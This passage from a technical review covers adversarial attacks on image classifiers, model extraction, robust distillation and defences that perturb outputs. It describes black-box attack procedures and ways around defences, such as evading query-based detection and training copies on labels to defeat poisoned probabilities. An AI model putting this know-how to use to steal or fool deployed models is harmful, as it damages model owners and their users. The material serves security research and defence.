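The copy's apparent advantage over direct attacks also comes more from the choice of attack method than from having a copy. Direct attacks with the fast gradient sign method fail on distilled networks even when other direct attacks succeed every time. Attacks that change only a few pixels transfer less well. On an undistilled victim, examples made with the Jacobian-based saliency map approach transferred 14.70% of the time on average when the attack changed 7% of the pixels, and 55.53% when it changed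 29%. The original tests of defensive distillation allowed attacks to change up to 14.3% of the pixels.

It is also unclear how much the queries contributed. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between two separately trained MNIST networks, with no queries between them. At ε = 0.3, examples made on one network fooled the other 50.7% of the time in one direction and 62.4% in the other. An attacker with a large labelled collection of digits could probably fool a distilled student without extracting anything. The main advantage of the 2016 attack is that it can start with only 100 images. Tramèr and colleagues advise researchers to test every new defence with transferred examples.

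Digits may be an unusually easy case. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) observes that the method works well where the images within a class look alike, and that nobody had yet shown it would work on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Later extraction results also suggest some caution. JBDA-TR, described earlier, creates its queries in a similar way, and its label-trained copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier was only 62.55% accurate. It is not known whether such a copy would fool a distilled CIFAR-10 student, but the attacker could get a much better copy by using natural photographs as queries.

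### Estimating gradients from probabilities

An attacker can also work on the victim directly. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient from small changes to the image, as in the early data-free extraction attacks. A common version takes B random directions u_1, …, u_B and computes

g = (1/B) Σ [L(x + μu_b) − L(x)] / μ · u_b

where μ is a small step and L is a loss calculated from the probabilities. Directions that raise the loss a lot count heavily in the sum, so g points roughly along the gradient. Other attacks skip the estimate. They propose a random change, keep it if the probabilities move the right way, and try again. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes both approaches, and considers attacks on probabilities generally stronger and harder to defend against than attacks on labels.

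Saturation can stop these attacks for the same reason that it stops direct gradient attacks. If the student's logits are (100, 60, 0), a small change to the image might shift the gap between the first two from 40 to 39. The first probability would still be 1.000 to three decimals, so every difference in the formula would be zero. Brendel and colleagues note that other defences that flatten a model's output around each image also block numerical estimates. The protection disappears if the service returns log-probabilities, which make the same change easy to see. Even if the service rounds its answers, the attacker still has the labels.

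### Walking along the boundary

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that an attacker who sees only labels has to search near a decision boundary, because labels seldom change elsewhere.

Brendel and colleagues built the first such attack that worked on large image classifiers, the Boundary Attack. It begins with an image that the victim already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it gradually towards the original:

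1. Take a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image.
2. Take a small step towards the original.
3. Ask the victim for a label. If the image is still misclassified, keep the new position, and otherwise go back.
4. Adjust the step size so that about half of the sideways steps leave the image misclassified, and repeat.

They tested it on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, built with Carlini and Wagner's code, and gave the attack only each network's top label. The figures are the median squared change per input value.

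| Attack | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 0.042 | fails | 0.000025 | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 | 0.000013 |

Brendel and colleagues call the alterations for distilled and undistilled networks "fairly similar". Measured as ordinary distances (the square roots of the reported figures), the alterations were about 8% larger with distillation on MNIST and 52% larger on CIFAR-10. The second increase is not negligible, and Carlini and Wagner had also found a larger effect on CIFAR-10 with their direct attacks. But the typical change on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.6 to 0.9 of a step on the 255-level brightness scale, which nobody would notice.

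The Boundary Attack throws away most of what it learns, because a step that fails only sends it back to where it was. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. Their attack goes to a point on the boundary, tries B small random steps of length δ around it, and computes

g = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

where φ is 1 if the victim misclassifies the new point and −1 if it does not. This is the earlier estimate with a yes-or-no answer in place of a loss. Chen and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the expected direction of g approaches that of the true gradient at the boundary as δ shrinks. The attack then moves in that direction, finds the boundary again by halving intervals towards the original image, and repeats.

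A student's large logits don't interfere with this, because φ depends only on which class scores highest. Chen and colleagues included defensive distillation among the defences they tested, and report that the attack remained competitive against them. *Back in Black*, a 2021 comparison of black-box attacks, notes that the attack did better than the Boundary Attack against several defences on MNIST when both used the same number of queries.

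### What hiding the probabilities costs the attacker

Returning only labels does make direct attacks require more queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that a good attack takes dozens of queries per image when the model returns probabilities and thousands when it returns only labels. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) gives a higher figure for labels, often up to tens of thousands. The label-only Boundary Attack took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge on ResNet-50, a large ImageNet classifier, though it needed far fewer to make the alteration hard to see.

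Newer label-only attacks are reducing the difference. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed for budgets below 100 queries. It changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, so it has to find only the pattern of signs. It makes its first guess from the frequencies in the original image, without using any queries, then flips the signs of whole regions and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. A roughly correct pattern is enough here too. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that an attack with the right signs for the top 20% to 30% of gradients can succeed more than 70% of the time on data such as CIFAR-10. They report that their method beats earlier label-only attacks, especially when queries are scarce, but this doesn't mean it succeeds as often with 100 labels as other attacks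 do with 100 probability vectors.

A direct attack sends many similar queries, so the owner can also try to stop it by recording queries and blocking any user who sends many near-copies of one image. This defence is not reliable either. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, which works this way, detected none of their attacks. The owner could also detect the queries used to train a copy, but Papernot and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread them over many accounts.

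An attacker can combine the two approaches by using a local model to choose promising directions and the victim's labels to correct them. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) develops this idea. Chen and colleagues say an earlier attack of this type needed significantly fewer queries than the plain Boundary Attack, but Liu and colleagues warn that the benefit shrinks when the local model's architecture is very different from the victim's.

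For an attacker with many images to alter, a copy is likely to be cheaper than querying the victim for each image, because it needs no more paid queries once it is trained. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, 1.2 million queries for one image would cost $120, and 5,000 would cost 50 cents. The 6,400 labels behind the hand-drawn copy would cost 64 cents, and that copy was used to alter 10,000 images, most of which then fooled the victim.

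## Does a student of a robust teacher resist adversarial examples, and is it easier to copy?

A student can learn real resistance to adversarial examples from soft labels if its teacher is already resistant. In a 2025 comparison on CIFAR-10, the best small student still classified about 53% of test images correctly under strong attack. Soft labels account for only a few percentage points of this, and the rest comes from training on altered images. It is less clear whether robustness makes a model easier to extract. One study found that it does, but its victim models were probably not very robust.

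### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made against the network itself. In its standard form, it looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss L that an attacker can cause by changing each pixel of the image x by at most ε. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Most methods approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method's step several times and limits any pixel change larger than ε to ε. Each update changes the network, so the trainer must make new adversarial examples for every batch. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8/255, or eight brightness steps per pixel.

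Adversarial training is slow and makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared it with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18, a fairly small network. Ordinary training gave 94.65% accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and 0% under attack, while adversarial training gave 83.38% and 45.83%. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail to change the answer. One of the four uses no gradients, which makes AutoAttack harder to defeat by gradient masking.

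Large networks gain more from adversarial training than small ones, so researchers turned to distillation to pass a large teacher's robustness on to a student small enough to run on a phone.

### Matching the teacher on altered images

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, proposed a method of the same name, ARD. It trains the student to give the teacher's answer even after an attacker has altered the image. The loss for one image is

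α · T² · KL(student(x + δ), teacher(x)) + (1 − α) · L(student(x), y)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, T is the temperature, and δ is the alteration to x that PGD computes in order to make the student misclassify it. The soft label comes from the unaltered image. In most of the experiments α is 1, which removes the hard label y from the loss, although PGD still uses y to find δ.

Zi and colleagues removed hard labels altogether. Their method, RSLAD, has the loss

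(1 − α) · KL(student(x), teacher(x)) + α · KL(student(x + δ), teacher(x))

and chooses δ to move the student's probabilities as far as possible from the teacher's soft label. The temperature stays at 1. With a teacher that scored 53.08% under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 student reached 51.49% with RSLAD and 49.19% with ARD.

TRADES, an adversarial training method that needs no separate teacher, reached 49.23%, about the same as ARD, so ARD's external teacher gave it no clear advantage over TRADES on this network. Zi and colleagues point out that TRADES is itself a kind of distillation, because it trains the network to match its own predictions for the unaltered image.

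The RSLAD student's robustness doesn't seem to come from gradient masking. Its accuracy was 60.01% under a single-step attack and 54.24% under a 20-step attack. Similar 20-step examples made on a separate network left it with 64.11%. More steps and more access to the student both made the attack stronger, as expected without gradient masking. Against defensive distillation, by contrast, examples made on a separate network succeeded where direct attacks with full access failed.

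### How much comes from the soft labels?

Goldblum and colleagues trained the same small student, MobileNetV2, on different combinations of images and labels. The soft labels below all came from ResNet-18 teachers, and the attack was 20-step PGD.

| Training images | Labels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Soft, ordinary teacher | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Unaltered | Soft, robust teacher | 76.86% | 38.21% |
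| Altered | Hard | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| Altered | Soft, ordinary teacher | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Altered | Soft, robust teacher | 79.47% | 50.22% |

Soft labels from an ordinary teacher gave the student no protection, even at a temperature of 30. When the student was trained on adversarially altered images, these labels gave 44.61% robust accuracy, slightly less than hard labels. Replacing the hard labels with a robust teacher's soft labels added 3.3 points, which is the fairest measure of what soft labels contribute to adversarial training.

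In the second row, the student gained considerable robustness from a robust teacher's soft labels without training on altered images, but the teacher had trained on them. The labels passed on part of what the teacher had learned, and the student lost most of that when the loss also included hard labels. Giving hard labels a weight of 1% reduced accuracy under attack from 38.21% to 28.36%, and 5% reduced it to 9.65%. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports a similar trade-off with RSLAD, in which original labels make the student more accurate and distilled labels make it more robust.

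A student trained on unaltered images doesn't always inherit its teacher's robustness. Goldblum and colleagues also tried two larger teachers, both WideResNets. One had 45.75% accuracy under attack and its student had 5.46%, while the other had 56.61% and its student had 21.69%. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.36% accuracy under attack produced a student with 1.30%.

The student that scored 5.46% had a clean accuracy of 92.49%, eight points above its teacher's. The teacher had probably memorised its training images and labelled them with near certainty, so its soft labels were almost hard. A student of the ResNet-18 teacher with a 30% weight on hard labels had nearly the same results, with a clean accuracy of 92.33% and a score of 7.54%.

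Zi and colleagues tested whether any kind of soft label would make a student resist adversarial examples. They trained ResNet-18 students on RSLAD's altered images and changed only the source of the labels.

| Soft labels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% |
| Ordinary teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% |
| Robust teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% |

Soft labels from an ordinary teacher did worse than smoothed labels, which contain no information about how an image resembles other classes. The teacher's labels also did worse than standard adversarial training with hard labels (45.83%), although that network had a different training schedule. The benefit therefore depends on what the teacher learned, not only on the labels being soft.

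### When a more robust teacher makes a weaker student

The available teachers have become much more robust since 2021, but students have not improved to match. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used RSLAD to distil four published teachers into ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. These are the scores under AutoAttack.

| Teacher's name | Teacher | Student |
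|---|---|---|
| Chen | 56.94% | 52.21% |
| Gowal | 63.38% | 41.08% |
| Rebuffi | 64.20% | 50.94% |
| Bartoldson | 73.71% | 44.07% |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. Two of the students did worse than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, which scored 46.46%. Zi and colleagues found that student robustness rose and then fell as teachers grew larger, and suggested that very large teachers were too complex to imitate. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Gowal's network is much smaller than Rebuffi's.

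Lee and Chung trace the difference to the teachers' confidence. The two unhelpful teachers stayed almost certain of the correct class even on images altered to fool the student. Their students kept improving on altered training images while getting worse on altered test images, a problem called robust overfitting. To test this explanation, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the true label into the outputs of a helpful teacher. As the labels became more confident, the student's behaviour under attack depended more on which training data it had received.

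Their remedy, SAAD, weights each training image by the entropy, or uncertainty, of the teacher's prediction on the altered image, so images with near-certain predictions count for very little. The table below shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an attack limit of 8/255.

| Training method | Teacher | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | None | 84.27% | 40.85% |
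| TRADES | None | 82.70% | 46.46% |
| RSLAD | Bartoldson | 84.28% | 44.42% |
| SAAD | Bartoldson | 84.27% | 50.34% |
| RSLAD | Chen | 84.12% | 50.58% |
| SAAD | Chen | 85.78% | 52.69% |

SAAD largely undoes the harm from a badly matched teacher, but with a well-matched one it barely beats the best earlier method, which scored 52.55%. Its top score is only 1.2 points above the 51.49% that Zi and colleagues reported for the same student architecture in 2021. SAAD's gains over TRADES are similar on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, SAAD reached 59.11% clean accuracy and 27.58% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.37% and 22.32% for TRADES.

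The protection is also fairly specific to the kind of alteration used in training. A SAAD student that scored 50.35% under AutoAttack scored 27.19% on a benchmark of six kinds of attack not used in its training, some with larger alterations. Attacks that only query the student did less damage than AutoAttack. One that uses only the student's predicted labels left it with 55.47% accuracy after up to 40,000 queries per image.

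Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, explain why confident labels do harm. They trained 60 ResNet-18s, using six methods with ten random starts each, and found that all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. For a much larger network, the number was 1,559. A large teacher can therefore be correct and confident about images that a small student can't learn to classify robustly.

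Their theoretical model has two classes. Let s and t be the student's and teacher's logits in favour of the correct class, and let σ turn a logit into a probability. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to s is

σ(s) − σ(t)

If the student can't represent the feature that identifies the image, s starts near 0 and σ(s) near 0.5. An uncertain teacher also gives 0.5, so the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. A confident teacher gives nearly 1, so the gradient is about −0.5 and training keeps pushing s up. The student can raise s only by memorising noise peculiar to that image, which eventually makes it easier to fool. Lee and Chung prove this for a two-layer network designed so that it can't use the feature, and report consistent results from experiments on real images.

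This explains the role of soft labels more clearly than the original argument for defensive distillation did. Soft labels help when they train the student not to be confident about images it cannot classify robustly. Hard labels and the soft labels of an overconfident teacher can't do this.

All these scores are upper limits, since a better attack might lower them. Certified training aims for a lower limit by proving that no alteration within ε changes the model's answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distils a teacher without such proofs into a student that has them for many images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, clean accuracy was 88.67% for the teacher and 79.21% for the student, accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.41% and 68.39%, and certified accuracy was about 0% and 65.08%. At 8/255, clean accuracy fell by almost 20 points, a large loss for most applications.

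### Extracting adversarially trained models

Students trained by ARD or RSLAD lack the saturated outputs of defensive distillation, the only feature of that method that could hinder an extractor. RSLAD uses a temperature of 1 throughout, and ARD starts from a teacher trained in the usual way, so neither method enlarges the logits. Zi and colleagues show that an ordinary teacher's probabilities are more concentrated on the correct class than a robust teacher's. A robust student that imitates its teacher well will therefore return softer probabilities, from which an extractor may learn more.

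Khaled and colleagues tested whether adversarially trained models are easier to extract. Their victim models were classifiers for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They started from a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet for SVHN and CIFAR-10, and trained a small network from scratch for MNIST. To defend a victim, they made adversarial examples from its training images using either the fast gradient sign method or PGD, added them to the training set, and retrained the model.

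The extractor used Knockoff Nets, made up to 50,000 queries, and trained each copy on the victim's full probabilities as soft labels. It queried the SVHN and CIFAR-10 victims with shrunken ImageNet photographs and the MNIST victim with pictures of clothes. Each copy had a different architecture from its victim. Khaled and colleagues give exact figures for SVHN, where they extracted one undefended victim and eight defended ones. The last three columns show the copies' accuracy.

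| SVHN victim | Victim's accuracy | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.14% | 57.17% | 71.65% | 84.29% |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.10 | 96.41% | 62.91% | 78.12% | 86.36% |
| PGD, ε = 0.10 | 96.47% | 65.39% | 76.26% | 85.72% |
| Average of all eight defended | 96.43% | 61.9% | 75.1% | 85.6% |

Fidelity follows the same pattern and is always 0.3 to 0.7 points higher than accuracy. Khaled and colleagues report that defended victims were also easier to copy on the other two datasets, especially with few queries. They report that copies of defended victims reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity of copies of undefended ones, although the largest ratio in the SVHN figures is 1.14.

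The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of queries grows. For the PGD victim in the table, it falls from 8.2 points at 15,000 queries to 1.4 at 50,000. At 50,000 queries, the copy of one of the eight defended victims was slightly worse than the copy of the undefended victim. Adversarial training may therefore save an extractor some queries, but an extractor who can make 50,000 gains little from it.

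Even the result for small budgets is uncertain. All eight defended victims were easier to copy than the undefended one with 15,000 queries, but all eight comparisons use the same undefended victim. If that victim happened to be hard to copy, or its extraction went badly, all eight gaps would be too large. The figures for the two victims trained at ε = 0.03 also match each other to two decimals at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which may be a mistake in the table, since different attacks produced their training examples.

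The bigger problem is that the victims may not have been very robust. Standard adversarial training makes new examples against the current network throughout training, whereas Khaled and colleagues made theirs in advance and added them to the training set. A network can learn to classify a fixed set of altered images correctly and still be vulnerable to new ones. Their victims also became slightly more accurate on clean images. An ε of 0.10 is about 25 brightness steps, three times the usual limit on CIFAR-10, where standard adversarial training lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 11 points. House numbers are easier to classify, but it would still be surprising if a network became robust to such large alterations without losing any clean accuracy.

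The defended victims may therefore have been easier to copy because they had trained on more varied images, not because they were robust. Extracting a victim retrained on the same number of randomly altered images would help distinguish the two explanations.

A victim that had lost accuracy in becoming robust, as models usually do, might even be harder to copy faithfully, because extractors reproduce a victim's mistakes much less often than its correct answers. At the rates Oliynyk and colleagues measured for a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, an extractor would copy the ordinary ResNet-18, with 94.65% accuracy, at about 94% fidelity and the adversarially trained one, with 83.38% accuracy, at about 86%. This estimate is rough, because a robust model's mistakes may be easier or harder to reproduce than an ordinary model's. Still, smoother behaviour and lower accuracy could affect extraction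 in opposite directions, and Khaled and colleagues tested victims that had lost no accuracy.

None of their victims was a distilled student either, so the results apply to ARD and RSLAD students only by analogy.

### Does a copy inherit the robustness?

Khaled and colleagues also found that copies of defended victims resisted adversarial examples better than copies of undefended ones, and they say the copies of defended victims were as robust as the victims themselves. But in explaining this result, they refer to examples crafted to fool the victim, which suggests that they did not attack the copies directly. Such transferred examples are a weaker test. The RSLAD student described earlier had 64.11% accuracy on transferred PGD examples but 54.24% on PGD examples crafted against it directly.

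The ARD experiments with unaltered images provide better evidence, because an extractor also trains a student on a finished model's outputs, and Goldblum and colleagues attacked each student directly. In the most favourable case, a ResNet-18 student kept 40.13% accuracy under attack, compared with 44.46% for its teacher. The smaller MobileNetV2 student kept 38.21%, and 35.44% when distilled at a temperature of 1, which gives the probabilities a service would normally return. But students of the larger teachers inherited much less robustness, and almost none on CIFAR-100. The students also trained on the teacher's own training images, which an extractor usually doesn't have. An extractor therefore can't count on its copy being robust.

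However, an extractor can train a copy to be robust. ARD needs the teacher's outputs only for unaltered images, and Goldblum and colleagues note that the trainer can store those outputs in advance. The trainer makes all the alterations against the student, on their own computer. An extractor who has already recorded a victim model's probabilities could therefore use ARD without sending any more queries.

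Even if the victim isn't robust, a thief could end up with a copy that is harder to fool than the original, though it would lose some clean accuracy. In the first table, the student of an ordinary teacher scored 44.61% under attack after training on altered images, while its teacher scored 0%. It's unclear how well this would work with unrelated query images, since the ARD students had suitable photographs.

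### Robustness as a form of privacy

*Robust Privacy* describes how robustness can help keep a model's input private. If a model provably gives the same label to every input within a distance R of x, someone who sees only the label can't tell which of those inputs the model received, so a larger R hides more about the input.

The paper obtains this guarantee from randomised smoothing. The service adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class wins with probability at least p_A and every other class has probability at most p_B, the label can't change within the distance

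R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, for example, R is about 0.13. Because the service estimates the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee has a small chance of failing.

One model inversion attack reconstructs faces from labels alone by making small changes to an image and checking whether the label changes. Smoothing hides many of these label changes. It cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 21%, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.4%.

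*Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) reached almost the opposite conclusion about inversion from *Robust Privacy*. It found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made reconstructed images clearer and closer to real training images. Starting from a plain grey image, the attack took three steps to produce an image that an ordinary network classified as a bird, and 1,136 steps for an adversarially trained network. The image for the ordinary network was a meaningless adversarial pattern, while the one for the robust network looked more like a bird. The two papers' results are compatible because the attacker in *Robust or Private?* had the network's gradients, whereas the attacker in *Robust Privacy* saw only smoothed labels. Neither result shows how easily an attacker could copy the model.

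*Robust Privacy* therefore tests extraction separately and treats it as something the method cannot prevent. The test used DisGUIDE, an attack that generates its own queries and needs only labels, against a CIFAR-10 classifier. More noise made both the copy and the victim less accurate, and the paper concludes that at least part of the apparent protection came from the victim's lower accuracy.

At σ = 0.08, raising the number of noisy copies per query from 10 to 100 increased the classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 81.6% and reduced the inversion attack's success from 12% to 8%. Against extraction, using more noisy copies also made the victim more accurate, but it tended to make the extracted model more accurate too. An extractor needs correct labels for many different images, rather than the ability to detect small changes around any single image, and a smoothed classifier has to provide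 those labels to be useful to its customers.

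## Can a classifier's outputs be altered so that copies trained on them fail?

Altering a classifier's outputs can make copies fail if the extractor trains directly on the altered probabilities. In several experiments, such copies lost a third or more of their accuracy. But most of these defences leave the top class unchanged so that honest customers still get the right answer, which lets an extractor ignore the probabilities and train on the labels alone. These defences therefore can't protect a model better than returning only labels would. They also don't stop any adversarial examples, because an input that fooled the classifier before still gets the same wrong label.

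### Rounding, truncating and softening

The mildest defence is to return fewer digits or fewer classes. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested rounding to one decimal place, which turns (0.12, 0.31, 0.26, 0.31) into (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3). In one test, the target was a ResNet-50 that distinguishes 200 species of bird (the CUB200 dataset) with 82.19% accuracy. A copy trained on its responses to 50,000 ImageNet photographs reached 71.28% accuracy with full probabilities, 63.27% with rounded ones and 49.10% with labels alone.

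That 22-point gap between probabilities and labels is far larger than the 3.8-point gap for the same attack on CIFAR-10, so hiding probabilities protects some classifiers more than the CIFAR-10 results suggested. Tang and colleagues think labels are enough on CIFAR-10 because it has so few classes. The number of classes can't be the only reason, because the gap was just 10.5 points on Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects with more classes than the bird dataset. Bird species also look very alike, so their probabilities may add more information beyond the label.

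An extractor can send several slightly shifted or rotated versions of each image and average the answers, which recovers part of what the service withholds. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) calls this the smoothing attack. If seven of ten versions get the label "sparrow" and three get "finch", the average is a soft label of 0.7 sparrow and 0.3 finch. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the attack raised the accuracy of the label-trained copy of the bird classifier from 49.10% to 53.33%, but it required several queries per image.

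When the bird classifier returned only labels, the best copy's fidelity fell from 79.67% to 57.59%, a larger drop than in its accuracy. Fidelity also fell more than accuracy on two of the other three datasets. This supports the earlier suggestion that wrong-class probabilities are especially useful for reproducing a victim's mistakes.

A service that returns the top few probabilities gives at least as much information as one that returns a label, and no more than one that returns the full probability vector.

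Raising the temperature of the outputs can instead make extraction easier. Ullah and Khojasteh divided a CIFAR-100 classifier's logits by 4 before the softmax (T = 4), and copies trained on the softened outputs gained 4.7 points of accuracy. Copies gained 1.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, but on CIFAR-10 they lost 1.0 point at T = 4 and 6.5 points at T = 12. The extractor in these tests used the softened outputs unchanged, but one who knew the temperature could have undone the softening.

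Ullah and Khojasteh attribute the difference to how much information each classifier's outputs could reveal. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave its top class a median probability above 0.99999, even without defensive distillation. An accurate classifier may therefore already have much of the saturation that defensive distillation produces.

### Noise that keeps the top class

*Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, by Taesung Lee and colleagues at IBM, adds a final layer that distorts each probability y_j:

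ŷ_j = α · [y_j − β · (s(γ · s⁻¹(y_j)) − 1/2)]

Here s is the sigmoid function, s(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), with inverse s⁻¹. The parameter β sets the size of the distortion, γ sets its shape, and α rescales the results to sum to 1. The layer, called a reverse sigmoid, lowers large probabilities and raises small ones. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the digit classifier's output (0.876, 0.118, 0.006) for the classes 7, 1 and 3 becomes (0.630, 0.175, 0.195). Class 7 still has the highest probability, but class 3 now ranks above class 1.

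An extractor can't simply invert the formula, because two different probabilities can give the same result. In this example, 0.006 and about 0.159 both become 0.241 before rescaling.

On CIFAR-10, the reverse sigmoid cut the fidelity of a copy trained with 19,200 queries from 82% to 40%. Taesung Lee and colleagues then gave the extractor knowledge of the defence and tried four responses:

- Adding the same distorting layer to the copy gave 10% fidelity, no better than guessing.
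- Training with a squared-error loss gave 18%.
- Training a small neural network to undo the distortion gave 22%.
- Discarding the probabilities and training on labels gave 78%.

Against an unprotected victim, an extractor using probabilities needed 4,800 queries to reach 78%. The defence therefore quadrupled the queries the extractor needed on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, an extractor with probabilities reached 97% fidelity from 300 images, while one with labels reached 96% from 19,200, which is 64 times as many. These increases make extraction harder, but a service that returned only labels would cause the same ones.

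### Why a label-only service sets the limit

The altered vector (0.630, 0.175, 0.195) shows the reason most clearly. The table shows how training on it would affect the half-trained copy from the earlier example, whose probabilities for the same image were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Each gradient is again the copy's probability minus the target.

| What the extractor trains on | Target for 7, 1, 3 | Gradient for 7, 1, 3 |
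|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | −0.276, 0.082, 0.194 |
| Altered probabilities | 0.630, 0.175, 0.195 | −0.030, 0.025, 0.005 |
| Label read from the altered probabilities | 1, 0, 0 | −0.400, 0.200, 0.200 |

The altered vector is close to the copy's current prediction, so training on it barely changes the copy. But the largest entry is still the one for 7. An extractor who replaces the vector with (1, 0, 0) gets the same target that a label-only service would have supplied, whatever the values of β and γ.

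The same argument applies to every defence that preserves the top class. An extractor can read off the labels and use any attack that works on a label-only service, including averaging over shifted images. Such a defence can still benefit the owner, because customers receive probabilities of some kind, but it never makes the model safer than returning only labels would.

### Answers chosen to mislead training

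Noise that merely hides information leaves the copy ignorant, whereas a well-chosen false answer can make it worse. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed this in 2019 under the name prediction poisoning. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes the returned vector as a weighted average:

y′ = (1 − α) · y + α · η

where y is the clean answer and α sets the strength. The poison η is the vector that turns the copy's weight update as far as possible from the direction that honest training would take. The owner can't see the copy's weights, so the calculation has to use a stand-in network. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaced the original approximate search with an algorithm that provably finds the best answer to a closely related problem.

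*ModelGuard* includes a simpler version, ModelGuard-W, which needs no stand-in. It returns the vector ŷ that minimises Σ ŷ_k log y_k, which moves probability to the classes to which the victim gives the lowest probability. The top class must stay the same, and the total change, Σ |ŷ_k − y_k|, must not exceed a limit ε. For the digit example with ε = 1, the solution is (0.500, 0.000, 0.500), with 7 slightly ahead before rounding. Training the half-trained copy on this vector lowers its logit for the correct digit and raises its logit for 3, the least likely digit.

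Tang and colleagues tested these defences on the bird classifier with several kinds of extractor. The figures are the copies' accuracy.

| Defence | Altered answers used as they are | Labels only | Learned recovery (D-DAE) | Partial Bayes attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.28% | 49.10% | 71.28% | 71.28% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 63.27% | 49.10% | 46.10% | 66.33% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 57.71% | 49.10% | 61.41% | 71.35% |
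| Prediction poisoning | 49.90% | 49.10% | 60.94% | 71.16% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.14% | 49.10% | 23.11% | 67.69% |
| ModelGuard-S | 52.97% | 49.10% | 45.51% | 55.56% |

The labels column is the same throughout because all these defences preserve the top class. ModelGuard-W looks by far the strongest if the extractor uses its outputs as they are, but an extractor who switches to labels gains 17 points.

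D-DAE is a more direct way to counter prediction poisoning. The extractor trains some small models, applies the known defence to their outputs, and trains another network to recover the original outputs from the altered ones. The extractor then runs the victim's outputs through this network. This recovered about half of the accuracy that poisoning had removed, but it failed against ModelGuard-W.

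Tang and colleagues' partial Bayes attack generates many possible clean vectors, applies the defence to each, and averages those whose altered versions match the answer received. It recovered nearly everything from the reverse sigmoid and prediction poisoning. However, to save computing time, Tang and colleagues generated the candidates close to the victim's true clean answer, which a real extractor wouldn't know. The last column is therefore a severe test of a defence and probably overstates what an extractor could achieve.

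### Giving many answers the same vector

ModelGuard-S avoids the recovery problem by giving many different inputs the same answer. The service keeps a list of stored vectors for each top class and handles a query as follows:

1. Compute the clean probabilities.
2. Return the first vector on the list for that top class that differs from them by at most ε in total.
3. If no stored vector is close enough, add the clean probabilities to the end of the list and return them.

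Suppose ε is 1 and the first image of a 7 gets (0.876, 0.118, 0.006), which the service stores. A later image of a 7 has clean probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). These differ from the stored vector by 0.552, which is less than ε, so the service returns the stored vector again. The extractor cannot work out from the two identical answers which image the classifier was less sure about. Tang and colleagues prove a lower limit on an extractor's average error in recovering the clean answers. This limit rises with the uncertainty that remains about the clean answers once the altered ones are known.

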